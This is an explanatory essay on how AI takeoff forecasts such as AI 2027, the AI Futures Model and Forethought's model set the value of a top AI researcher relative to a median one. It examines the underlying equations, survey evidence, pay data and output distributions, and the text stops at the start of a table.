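# How AI takeoff forecasts set the value of a top researcher relative to a median one

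## What takeoff forecasts calculate and where researcher quality enters

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating coding or research at an AI company to far exceeding the best humans. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last, usually as a series of dates for milestones along the way. Published estimates range from a few months to decades, and many of their inputs are educated guesses. One such input is the top-to-median ratio, which is how many times more research value a top researcher produces than a median one. Forecasters disagree about what counts as value and who counts as a researcher, but they need a figure like this because they describe future AIs by comparing them with human researchers and then have to convert the comparison into a speed.

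### The feedback loop

AI developers make systems more capable by using more computing power, or compute, and by improving their software, which here includes algorithms, training data and techniques applied to a model after its main training. Software efficiency is the capability they get from a given amount of compute. If new methods let a company train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, software efficiency has risen tenfold.

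The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, measures progress mainly by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that trains on the same chips with software ten times as efficient has ten times the effective compute. Calculating software efficiency requires first deciding which models are equally capable, so effective compute always depends on a separate measure of capability. The AI Futures Project conceded this in an August 2026 update and added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught".

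Human researchers have so far directed the work on software, with growing help from AI. Once AIs can do the research themselves, better AI supplies more and better research labour, which raises software efficiency and so produces still better AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) simulates this feedback loop with a fixed amount of compute. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, also concentrates on software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

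The loop's strength at any moment is the AI research uplift, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company would need five weeks without AI to make the software progress it now makes in one, the uplift is 5.

The loop has already started, but its strength is hard to estimate. The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. That figure covers all progress, including progress from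 extra compute, so the speedup of software research alone is presumably higher. Outsiders can check little of METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The equation for software progress

Most of the models share one equation, which they take from the economics of growth:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and the exponent β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each improvement increases the research effort needed for the next one. Constant effort would keep software improving at a constant percentage rate forever if β were zero.

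If β is 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration, the term S^(−β) falls to about 76% of its previous value each time software efficiency doubles. A research team of constant size and skill that needs 12 months for one doubling will need about 16 months for the next and 21 for the one after.

If AIs do the research, research effort rises as software improves. If each doubling of software efficiency makes effort 1.5 times as large, effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and successive doublings take 12, 10.6 and 9.3 months. If each doubling makes effort only 1.2 times as large, they take 12, 13.2 and 14.5 months. The break-even factor for β = 0.4 is 1.32 per doubling. A small difference in how much better AIs get at research can therefore determine whether a takeoff speeds up or slows down.

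Forethought states the same condition in terms of r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At fixed compute, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works out the extreme case, in which research effort equals the efficiency of the AI systems times the compute that runs them. If r is above 1 in that case, the equation gives infinite software efficiency in a finite time. No real system could reach that, so Forethought assumes a ceiling on how good software can become and lowers r step by step as software approaches it.

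### What research effort consists of

Counting researchers, the simplest way to measure R, misses a distinction that matters a great deal for takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment implementation (coding up, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results). They expect AI to master implementation sooner, because data on coding is plentiful and a program is easier to grade than a research decision.

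The AI Futures Project builds the same division into its later model, where research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. Experiment throughput, the rate at which a company completes experiments, depends on coding labour and on experiment compute, the share of the company's chips set aside for experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results, as distinct from skill at coding the experiments. Taste determines how much each experiment is worth, so if two teams both run a hundred experiments a month and one team's experiments yield twice as much usable improvement, that team has twice the taste and contributes twice the research effort.

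Research taste can also substitute for compute. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste in AI systems, defines a researcher as having twice an expert's experimental taste if they reach the expert's score with half the serial experimental compute.

That property is why taste matters most once AI has automated coding. Suppose a project takes ten days, five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. An AI that codes a hundred times faster cuts the total to just over five days, so the project goes about twice as fast. Making the AI a thousand times faster would save only about another hour. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply similar reasoning to a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and in many copies. They guess that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall software progress only about fivefold.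 The fivefold estimate already includes some gain from using the waiting time and the chips more cleverly.

Past that point, the company can buy more chips, which takes time and money, or choose better experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, further gains in coding matter less as experiment compute runs short. The fastest takeoffs usually involve a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of uplift takes less time than the last through better research taste alone.

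Forecasters disagree about how much a shortage of compute slows research. Forethought combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which enough extra labour can always make up for fixed compute, though with diminishing returns. In its middle estimate, quadrupling labour doubles research input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, also uses a Cobb-Douglas function. The AI Futures Model treats labour and compute as slight complements, so adding more of only one eventually stops helping. Kwa doubts that this matters much over the period in question, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100. The AI Futures Model also leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Eli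 Lifland, one of the model's creators, cites this as a reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts.

Kwa's model uses the software equation above but has no separate term for taste, because Kwa regards the early forms of taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. METR therefore uses the model to forecast when AI will automate AI research, and Kwa does not offer it as a forecast of what follows. Kwa notes that takeoff could go faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

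### From rank to output

Forecasters usually define their milestones by rank among humans. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do the job of the best human AI researcher, and the AI 2027 definition also requires it to be thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. A later milestone is the Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), whose lead over a company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, on a logarithmic scale.

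The equation needs the size of R, not a rank, though ranks are easier to picture. A company whose researchers all have median taste could replace each of them with an AI that matches the best researcher in the field. Research effort would rise by half if the best researcher is worth 1.5 times the median one, and tenfold if the best is worth ten times the median. The milestone is the same in both cases, but the pace of progress afterwards is very different, so a forecast needs the top-to-median ratio to convert the milestone into a pace.

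To convert ranks other than the very top, a modeller also has to assume how skill is distributed among researchers, and usually chooses a lognormal distribution. In an ordinary bell curve, such as that of adult height, the standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the middle. About 84% of people are less than one standard deviation above the middle, and each further standard deviation adds the same number of centimetres. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation of the logarithm multiplies the value by the same factor. Most researchers are then fairly close together in productivity, with a long tail of much more productive ones.

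The table shows this calculation for two made-up populations. Each standard deviation multiplies research value by 1.5 in one and by 2 in the other.

| Standard deviations above the median | Share of researchers below | Value at ×1.5 each | Value at ×2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 3.4 | 8 |
| 9 | effectively everyone | 38 | 512 |

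The best of 750 researchers would be roughly three standard deviations above the median, so the top-to-median ratio is 3.4 in one population and 8 in the other. The last row shows the SIAR, which is six standard deviations above the top researcher, or nine above the median. Its value relative to the median is therefore the cube of the top-to-median ratio. The two populations differ by a factor of 2.4 in the top researcher's relative value and by a factor of 13 in the SIAR's.

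No human stands nine standard deviations above the median, so the AI Futures Project defines the rank exactly using a hypothetical population. It imagines drawing unlimited researchers from the process that produced the company's actual staff, as if from parallel Earths, then finds the AI's percentile among them and converts it to standard deviations. The project separately assumes that research value keeps multiplying by the same factor so far beyond anyone who has lived, and people who have existed can provide only indirect evidence for this.

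The ratio also affects the feedback loop. A modeller who measures taste in standard deviations must also estimate the taste slope, which is how many human standard deviations of research taste AIs gain per doubling, or per tenfold increase, of effective compute. Suppose AIs gain half a standard deviation per doubling, with compute and coding held fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies taste, and with it research effort, by 1.22 in the population with a ratio of 3.4 and by 1.41 in the population with a ratio of 8. With β at 0.4 the break-even factor was 1.32, so progress slows down in the first population and speeds up in the second, even though only the assumed spread among human researchers differs.

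### The main models

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and tracks the share that AI can do as effective compute grows. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes a similar account of automation in a model of the whole economy, where investment and research on hardware and software determine the amount of effective compute.

In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next with no added training compute, and then how much AI would shorten that time. The value of a top researcher relative to a median one affects the forecast through these speedups. Davidson and Houlden's model, published for Forethought in August 2025, has no separate term for research taste. It converts a gain in AI capability into the number of extra parallel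 copies of the AI that would speed up progress by the same amount, so researcher quality enters through that conversion rate.

Lifland, Halstead, Kastner and Kokotajlo released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 forecast. It has explicit settings for the ratio and the taste slope, and lets compute grow during takeoff. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised both settings and began to simulate the training runs that turn better software into a better model, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. Economic models from 2026 address the matching question of how much more progress a dollar of spending on research in general would buy if highly intelligent artificial researchers did the work.

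## Deciding what the ratio compares

The claim that a top AI researcher is worth five times a median one is hard to use without knowing what the ratio compares. It could measure output, skill or pay, and it could compare two people or two whole companies. The median researcher could be the median at a leading AI company or across the whole field, and the top researcher could be the best person alive or anyone in the top tenth. These choices can change the ratio by a factor of ten or more for the same set of researchers.

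### Value of what

The broadest measure is a researcher's total output, which is all the progress they make with the chips, colleagues and information they have. The value of their labour is narrower because it excludes the time they lose to compute shortages. Value per experiment is how much a company learns from each experiment the researcher selects. Some people also infer value from pay, which is easier to observe.

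Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of the ten and a "merely very good" researcher gets them from two, so the superstar is worth 1.5 times as much per experiment. If the company also let the superstar run twice as many experiments, the ratio of total output would be 3.

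The ratio of pay could be much higher than the ratio of ability. A small improvement to a model with almost a billion users is worth a great deal, and a company short of compute cannot get the same improvement by hiring two lesser researchers. Epoch AI argues that because of this, which economists call the superstar effect, a researcher only twice as good as the median could earn far more than twice as much.

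The value of labour is also easy to confuse with the speed of research progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the SIAR by the value of its labour, excluding compute bottlenecks, but they estimate the gap from a survey about how fast a whole company's research would go. In Forethought's model, a company whose labour became four times as valuable would progress only about twice as fast. The AI Futures Project's later model uses value per selected experiment, so a ratio of 4 in that model means four times the research effort.

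### Who replaces whom

In a company of five researchers whose outputs are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 4, the best produces four times as much as the median. If outputs simply add up, the company produces 7.8 in total, and the gain from better researchers depends on who replaces whom.

| Change | Output before | Output after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best replaces one median researcher | 7.8 | 10.8 | 1.4 |
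| Five bests replace five medians | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Five bests replace the actual staff | 7.8 | 20 | 2.6 |

The actual company gains less than an all-median company would because it already employs its best researcher, who produces just over half of its output. Its gain also depends on how much the other researchers produce. If the second-best researcher produced 3 instead of 1.5, an all-best company would still produce 4 times as much as an all-median one, but about 2.2 times as much as the actual company.

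A forecast may need both figures. To estimate how much faster a company would progress if AIs as good as its best researcher took over, the modeller should start from the actual staff. To work out what a SIAR is worth, the modeller needs the full gap between the median researcher and the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the actual company starts halfway up that gap on a logarithmic scale, whereas the company in the example starts about a third of the way up. The two figures are easy to mix up, and Davidson once used AI 2027's 2.5, which is measured from the actual company, in a calculation that needed its 6.25, which is measured from a company of median researchers.

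### Which population, and who counts as top

Frontier AI companies hire selectively, so their median researcher is well above the median for the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at one of these companies has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. They estimate that a company's best researcher has about three times the taste of its median researcher. If that person is also the best in the field, the ratio of best to median across the field is between about 9 and 30.

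The choice matters even more for AIs beyond the human range. An AI that leads the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best is worth 9 times the best researcher if the ratio is 3, 81 times if it is 9, and 900 times if it is 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the company's researchers to define the SIAR but the whole field to define artificial superintelligence. The AI Futures Project makes a similar switch, from researchers at the leading AI project to professionals in general. "Twice the gap" is therefore a much bigger jump in one definition than in the other.

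Selective hiring also changes the shape of the distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland take salaries as evidence that the gap between a company's worst researcher and its median is significantly smaller than the gap between its median and its best, presumably because the company tries not to hire anyone below some standard. If so, someone who estimated the spread from the lower half of the staff would underestimate the top. Using all adults as the population would be useless, since most people could not do AI research at all.

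"Top" needs a definition too. In a lognormal population where each standard deviation multiplies value by 1.5, a researcher at the 90th percentile is worth 1.7 times the median, about half as much as one at the 99.9th. If a quoted ratio of 3 refers to the 90th percentile, a lognormal distribution puts the 99.9th at about 14 times the median, so misreading the percentile can cause a large error.

The best researcher is an awkward reference point because their value relative to the median depends on how many researchers there are. In the same ×1.5 population, the best of 100 researchers is typically worth 2.8 times the median, and the best of 10,000 about 4.8 times. As a company grows, its ratio will tend to rise even if it keeps hiring people of the same quality, and any milestone that refers to its best researcher will become harder to reach.

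### How much of the gap is skill

A forecast needs the part of the ratio that comes from the best researcher's skill, because an AI with the same skill would reproduce that part. A human researcher's output also depends on compute, staff and what the researcher happens to know, and a company cannot multiply all of these by copying the AI.

AI companies ration compute, and researchers they value highly can get more of it. Companies competing for elite researchers offer vast computing resources as well as enormous pay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Tom McGrath, a researcher who left Google in 2023, says in Advisor Perspectives (2026) that people who work on a lab's priorities get "the carrot of compute", while the stick is getting no chips at all.

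Unequal access to chips could distort the ratio. Suppose that output in the five-person company is proportional to chips, and that the best researcher has twice as many chips as each colleague. The best researcher is then only twice as skilled as the median. Copies of that person would have to share the chips the company already has, so a company of copies would produce 2 times as much as a company of median researchers, instead of 4 times, and about 1.5 times as much as the actual company, instead of 2.6 times.

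Studies of published papers suggest that compute explains fairly little of the difference in their impact. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers that used more compute tended to get more citations, though they think that reputation, institutional resources and researchers' networks probably contribute. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing. Among those that gave enough detail about their chips, ten times the compute was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. The fifth of papers with the most compute accounted for more than 80% of the total compute but only about 30% of the citations.

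This is some evidence that compute doesn't explain most of the gap between researchers, but I would not rely on it for frontier companies.

 

Of the 2025 papers that stated a number of chips, only about 12% used nine or more. But when Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own reports, 46% of the authors had used more chips than their paper stated. Errors like these usually make a measured link look weaker than it is. Citations per paper also miss any effect of compute on how many papers a researcher can write. Comparing companies does not solve the problem, because the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, as Epoch AI notes in another essay.

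Senior researchers also have more people working for them. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, studied 78,802 American academics and found that those at the most prestigious universities published about twice as much as those at the least prestigious. They attribute the difference largely to bigger research groups. Group size probably doesn't explain all of it, since papers written without group members also increased with prestige, by 0.04 a year for each tenth of the ranking, compared with 0.06 for papers written with them. Junior staff were also less concentrated at top universities in computer science than in any other field where professors usually publish with their groups. Still, an AI with a professor's skill would need junior staff, human or artificial, to match the professor's total output.

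At an AI company, senior researchers often choose projects for other people. Choosing well is part of research taste, so an AI could reproduce it, but five copies of a research director cannot each direct the other four. On the other hand, the best researcher's own output may understate their value. Suppose the other four people in the example would produce only half as much without the best researcher's guidance. Five median researchers without that guidance would then produce 2.5 instead of 5, and the ratio of an all-best company's output to an all-median company's would be 8.

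Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and Epoch AI gives this private knowledge as a separate reason for their high pay. A rival might pay a great deal for it, but the researcher's current employer has already paid for the experiments. If the employer gives its AIs the records of those experiments, an AI with median taste will know the results as well as one with the best taste. Everyone's output may rise, but the part of the gap that came from private knowledge will shrink.

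### Copies of one person

Five people as good as the best researcher can catch each other's blind spots, but five copies of that researcher may share the same ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce their estimated speedup for this reason.

Suppose there are ten useful ideas to find, and a median researcher would notice two of them and the best researcher three. Five median researchers searching independently would find 6.7 of the ideas on average, and five different people as good as the best researcher would find 8.3. Five copies of the best researcher that all noticed the same ideas would find only three, fewer than the five median researchers.

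Even without copying, the company of top researchers finds only 1.2 times as many ideas as the company of median ones, although each top researcher alone is worth 1.5 median ones. Top researchers more often find something that a colleague has already found. Returns also diminish in a model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, described by Epoch AI, in which the value of each extra researcher of a given quality falls exponentially. A ratio for individuals can therefore overstate the gain from replacing every median researcher in a company with a top one.

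The example exaggerates both effects. New ideas keep appearing, human colleagues do not search independently because they read the same papers, and a company could give its AI copies different information or instructions.

Copies may also lack the range of expertise that a company needs. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters in an article in Gulf Times that AI labs look for "specialised and complementary expertise". Kokotajlo and Lifland partly address this by requiring a SAR to also match other top researchers in their own specialities. But copies of an AI that meets this requirement could still all make the same mistake.

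### A checklist for reading a quoted ratio

- Does the figure measure total output, labour, value per experiment or pay? If it measures labour, does the model allow separately for limited compute?
- Does it compare two individuals or two companies? If it compares companies, does the starting company have all-median staff or its actual staff?
- Who is in the population, and how many of them are there?
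- Is "top" a percentile or the single best person?
- Did the top researchers have more chips, more staff or better information than the median ones?
- Would the replacements be different people of equal skill, or copies of one?

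## Getting a number from surveys, pay and output data

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that researchers at the same AI company differ greatly in how well they select experiments. They base this on conversations with people at these companies, a small survey, and differences in pay, but only the survey produced a number. The AI Futures Project later ran a slightly larger survey for its new model. Neither survey had more than a dozen respondents, so a modeller also has to check whether pay or records of output imply a similar figure.

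### Eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked each friend to imagine two versions of their company, one in which everyone was as good as its best researcher and one in which everyone was as good as its median researcher, and to estimate how much faster research would go in the first. The forecast gives only a paraphrase of the question.

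The median survey answer was 6.25, higher than the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed before seeing the answers. For experiment selection alone, the median was 3.25. If experiment selection and engineering skill multiply, engineering accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9, so respondents apparently thought top researchers stand out more for choosing experiments than for building them. The 1.9 is a rough estimate because medians of separate answers may not multiply exactly.

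Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey's figure rather than averaging it with their own guess. They take the square root of the ratio to estimate the gain from raising a company's actual staff to the level of its best researcher. The survey's figure gave 2.5, modestly higher than the 2 their guess would have given.

The forecast then rounds the survey results differently in different places. Each figure below is the ratio of the best researcher's value to the median researcher's, and the last column squares it. The square is the value, relative to the best researcher, of an AI that surpasses that researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median.

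| Figure | Where it appears in the forecast | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | Account of the survey | 39 |
| About 6.5 | Estimate of the SIAR's speedup | 42 |
| About 6 | Reply to the objection that compute drives most progress | 36 |
| About 5 | Calculation of diminishing returns | 25 |
| 3.25 (selection only) | Estimate of the SIAR's speedup | 10.6 |
| About 3 (selection only) | Discussion of how high the speedup could go | 9 |

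Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the survey, but a change in the description matters more. The forecast uses "about 6" to compare a company of copies of the best researcher with a company of copies of the median researcher, with a fixed compute budget. The paraphrased question mentions neither copies nor compute. Someone who had those conditions in mind might well have given a lower number, since copies share blind spots and better researchers would soon run short of chips.

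### Twelve answers and the figure of 3.7

The AI Futures Project's later survey asked 12 respondents about the median researcher, the 90th-percentile researcher and the top researcher. The 90th-percentile figure lets the project check the shape of the curve as well as its height, though the project warns against relying much on so few answers.

In the December 2025 version of its model, the AI Futures Project valued a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median researcher. This ratio measures value per selected experiment, so it is most naturally compared with the earlier survey's 3.25, not its 6.25. The project says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

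How well 3.7 agrees with 3.25 depends on how many colleagues the first eight respondents had in mind. Fitting a lognormal distribution to their answer gives a 99.9th percentile of 3.7 times the median if they were thinking of the best of about 220 researchers, and about 3.1 times if they were thinking of the best of 1,000.

Other informal guesses are much higher. In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a forum comment about runaway improvement in research taste, the commenter guesses that the very best professional researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project's 3.7 implies a factor of only 2.2 between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles.

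Part of this disagreement may be about who counts as the very best. If the commenter meant the best researcher in a thousand, a lognormal distribution puts that person at about 50 times the median, far above the AI Futures Project's figure of 3.7. If the commenter meant the best in a million, the factor of ten includes researchers so rare that a single company would seldom employ one. The researcher at the 99.9th percentile is then worth only about 8 times the median, which is still about twice the AI Futures Project's figure.

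### Problems with the survey answers

Eight answers are too few to estimate a median precisely. Even if Kokotajlo and Lifland had picked their respondents at random from everyone at the two companies, the 93% confidence interval for the median opinion would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. With 12 random respondents, the interval from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest would have a confidence level of about 96%.

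The forecast does not list the eight answers, but answers to a similar question varied widely. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies how much faster AI progress would go if a company had 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times.

The eight were also friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and friends tend to share opinions and sources of information. Their agreement with the two forecasters that the gap is large is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from strangers would be. But they had seen frontier research from the inside, which a random sample of AI researchers would not have.

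None of the respondents had seen either of the companies in the question. At best, a respondent has watched strong and weak researchers run projects and has to scale up from there to a whole company, allowing for duplicated ideas, shared chips and the influence the best people already have on everyone else. People do not do such calculations consistently. Forethought's interviewees also estimated the speedup from each of several causes, such as better debugging and better priorities. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that multiplying those estimates gave an average of about 14, while the interviewees' direct estimates of the total speedup averaged about 5. This inconsistency is a particular concern for the 3.25, which is an estimate of one cause among several.

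Respondents may also have confused faster labour with faster progress. One form included questions about the range of skill among human researchers and an optional question about how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland saw this confusion in answers to the optional question. Judging from the other answers on the form, Lifland thought that at least two people had not understood the difference, and that researchers in general underestimate how much bottlenecks limit progress when labour speeds up.

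Confusing labour with research speed could change what the 6.25 means. In the middle estimate of Forethought's takeoff model, quadrupling labour only doubles research input. If the respondents were thinking of labour worth 6.25 times as much, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. If they meant research speed, the labour behind it would have to be worth 39 times as much. This problem affects the 3.25 less, because choosing better experiments raises progress directly even when the number of experiments is fixed.

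METR (2026) found a similar gap in a much larger survey about AI tools. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR had intended two of its three value questions to be roughly equivalent, yet people answered them differently.

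METR also has evidence that people misjudge their own speed. In an experiment in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. In the later survey, seven people gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. These people were describing their own recent work, which should be easier to judge than an imaginary company. But their errors were about help from AI, and nobody has shown that people exaggerate differences between colleagues as much.

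Respondents may also underestimate the gap if they think only about the best researcher's own experiments and forget how much that person improves everyone else's. Using the median answer limits the effect of one or two extreme responses. The surveys are reasonable evidence that people inside AI companies consider the best researcher several times as valuable as the median one, but they aren't precise enough for a modeller to choose between 3 and 6.

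### Why pay is weak evidence of skill

Pay gaps are larger than most of these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers at frontier companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who have million-dollar salaries, and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc. These figures are rough, and those for superstars come from news reports.

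A modeller who uses pay ratios as the top-to-median ratio for researchers assumes that pay rises in proportion to skill, but the superstar effect means a small gap in skill can produce a large gap in pay.

Differences in pay can greatly exaggerate differences in skill. For example, a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, nearly all at the median level, and values a year of software progress at $20 billion. Each median researcher contributes about $20 million of that, but the company pays them only $1 million because it can easily replace them with someone just as good. A researcher with twice the median's skill contributes an extra $20 million that no replacement would provide. If rival companies bid for this person, their pay could rise to $21 million, which is 21 times the median pay for twice the skill.

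Pay also varies more in some occupations than in others for reasons unrelated to differences in skill. In American data that Epoch AI cites, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. A film can reach millions of people, while a truck driver can deliver only one load at a time.

Competition also makes it harder to infer a researcher's value from pay. If AI companies believe they are racing for an enormous prize, they may pay a great deal for a small improvement in their chances. Epoch AI suggests this could explain the $100 million packages Meta reportedly offered OpenAI researchers. Companies could also be wrong about how much researcher quality matters. Some of the highest-paid researchers manage teams, so part of their pay is for management.

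High pay shows that companies short of compute do not think they can replace a top researcher with several cheaper ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland use it in roughly this way to argue against the view that compute matters far more than researchers. High pay is evidence of a gap in quality, but it is little help in estimating the size of that gap.

### From output to a ratio

A modeller can use output records instead of asking for opinions, but the resulting ratio depends heavily on how output is distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the more productive half of a group of software developers produces 3 times as much as the less productive half.

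A takeoff model needs the gap between the top and the median, so a modeller has to assume a shape for the distribution. If output is lognormal, its logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, and the 3 compares the average output of the two halves, then

Φ(σ) / (1 − Φ(σ)) = 3

where Φ(σ) is the share of an ordinary bell curve that lies below σ standard deviations above its middle. The solution is σ ≈ 0.67, which means that each standard deviation multiplies output by about 2. A developer at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations above the median, would then produce about 8 times as much as the median developer.

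The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Every row starts from the same made-up factor of 3 between the two halves.

| Assumption | 99.9th percentile relative to the median |
|---|---|
| Lognormal; 3 compares the averages of the two halves | 8 |
| Lognormal; 3 compares the middle developer in each half | 12 |
| Lognormal; averages, but half the variance in log output is luck or measurement error | 4.4 |
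| Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail; averages | 38 |

The third row matters for any ratio based on output. Some developers produce more because they get easier tasks or have a good year, and an AI with the same skill would not have the same luck. Longer records help because luck tends to even out over many projects, but the best-known AI researchers often owe their reputation to one or two big successes.

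The Pareto row shows that two populations can have the same ratio between their halves while their best members differ by a factor of nearly five. To choose between the two distributions, a modeller would need data on the top 1% or 0.1% of developers, and a reason to think that researchers at AI companies follow the same pattern.

Such a figure for developers would not be directly comparable with the AI 2027 survey's 6.25, because it would describe individual output, while the survey figure is about the speed of a whole company's research. Under Forethought's middle estimate, labour worth 8 times as much would speed up research by about 2.8 times. Data on developers' output could help check the factor of 1.9 that the survey seems to leave for engineering, but not the 3.25 for experiment selection.

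### What a better study would ask

A better survey would start from a project the respondent has seen. Forethought's interviewers asked each researcher to describe a significant AI project of their own that had lasted at least a month, then asked how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI labour. A survey could measure the top-to-median ratio in the same way. A respondent could pick a real project led by one of the company's best researchers and estimate how many experiments the team would have needed to get the same result if a median researcher had chosen them, with the same engineers and chips. The answer would be in terms of value per experiment, and the respondent would not have to work out how labour turns into progress.

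The survey should ask the question in more than one way. METR asked people how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A survey about researchers could ask how many median researchers a company would need to replace its best one, and whether any number would be enough. METR expected this kind of question to produce larger answers than a question about time, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but it did not clearly find that. Respondents may not account for this interference on their own, so the analyst should compare the answers to both kinds of question before using either.

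Asking about several ranks near the top would also help. Tom Davidson has suggested that the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best might be as large as the gap between the median and the best, because the best person finds ideas that nobody else can. By contrast, in a lognormal population with the AI Futures Project's ratio of 3.7, the best of 1,000 researchers is worth only about 1.5 times the tenth best. If well-informed respondents consistently said the best was worth 3 or 4 times the tenth best, the lognormal curve would be wrong in the region from which forecasters extrapolate to superhuman AI.

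METR recommends surveying managers and people who study productivity over individual contributors. Research managers at AI companies have seen many people's projects succeed and fail, and some of them decide who gets chips. A useful survey would reach many of them at several companies and publish every answer with names removed. It would also need to guard against a low response rate, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey.

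Even a good survey collects opinions, and nobody can check an opinion about a company staffed entirely by median researchers. Forecasts of defined events are easier to check. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If AI meets that condition, people can compare the forecasts with what happens.

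An AI company could estimate the ratio more directly with an experiment. It could give top and median researchers the same list of proposed experiments and the same background information, ask each researcher to choose ten, and run the whole list. Comparing how much each group's choices improved the company's models would measure skill at choosing experiments with compute and staff held equal, much as benchmarks of research taste try to do for AIs. The test wouldn't measure skill at coming up with ideas unless the researchers also wrote the proposals. The company would need to repeat it many times, because one lucky choice could make a median researcher look like the best.

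## How the AI 2027 takeoff forecast multiplies by the ratio

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the April 2025 takeoff forecast with a model whose median takeoff is slower, so the dates below no longer reflect the forecasters' views. The arithmetic is still useful because it is simple enough to check by hand and shows each place where a ratio from a small survey enters a forecast.

### From milestones to dates

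The forecast starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and goes through the SAR and the SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. The table gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates of the uplift at each milestone and of how long humans alone would take to reach the next one.

| Milestone | Uplift | Human-only time to next milestone | Forecast time to next milestone |
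|---|---|---|---|
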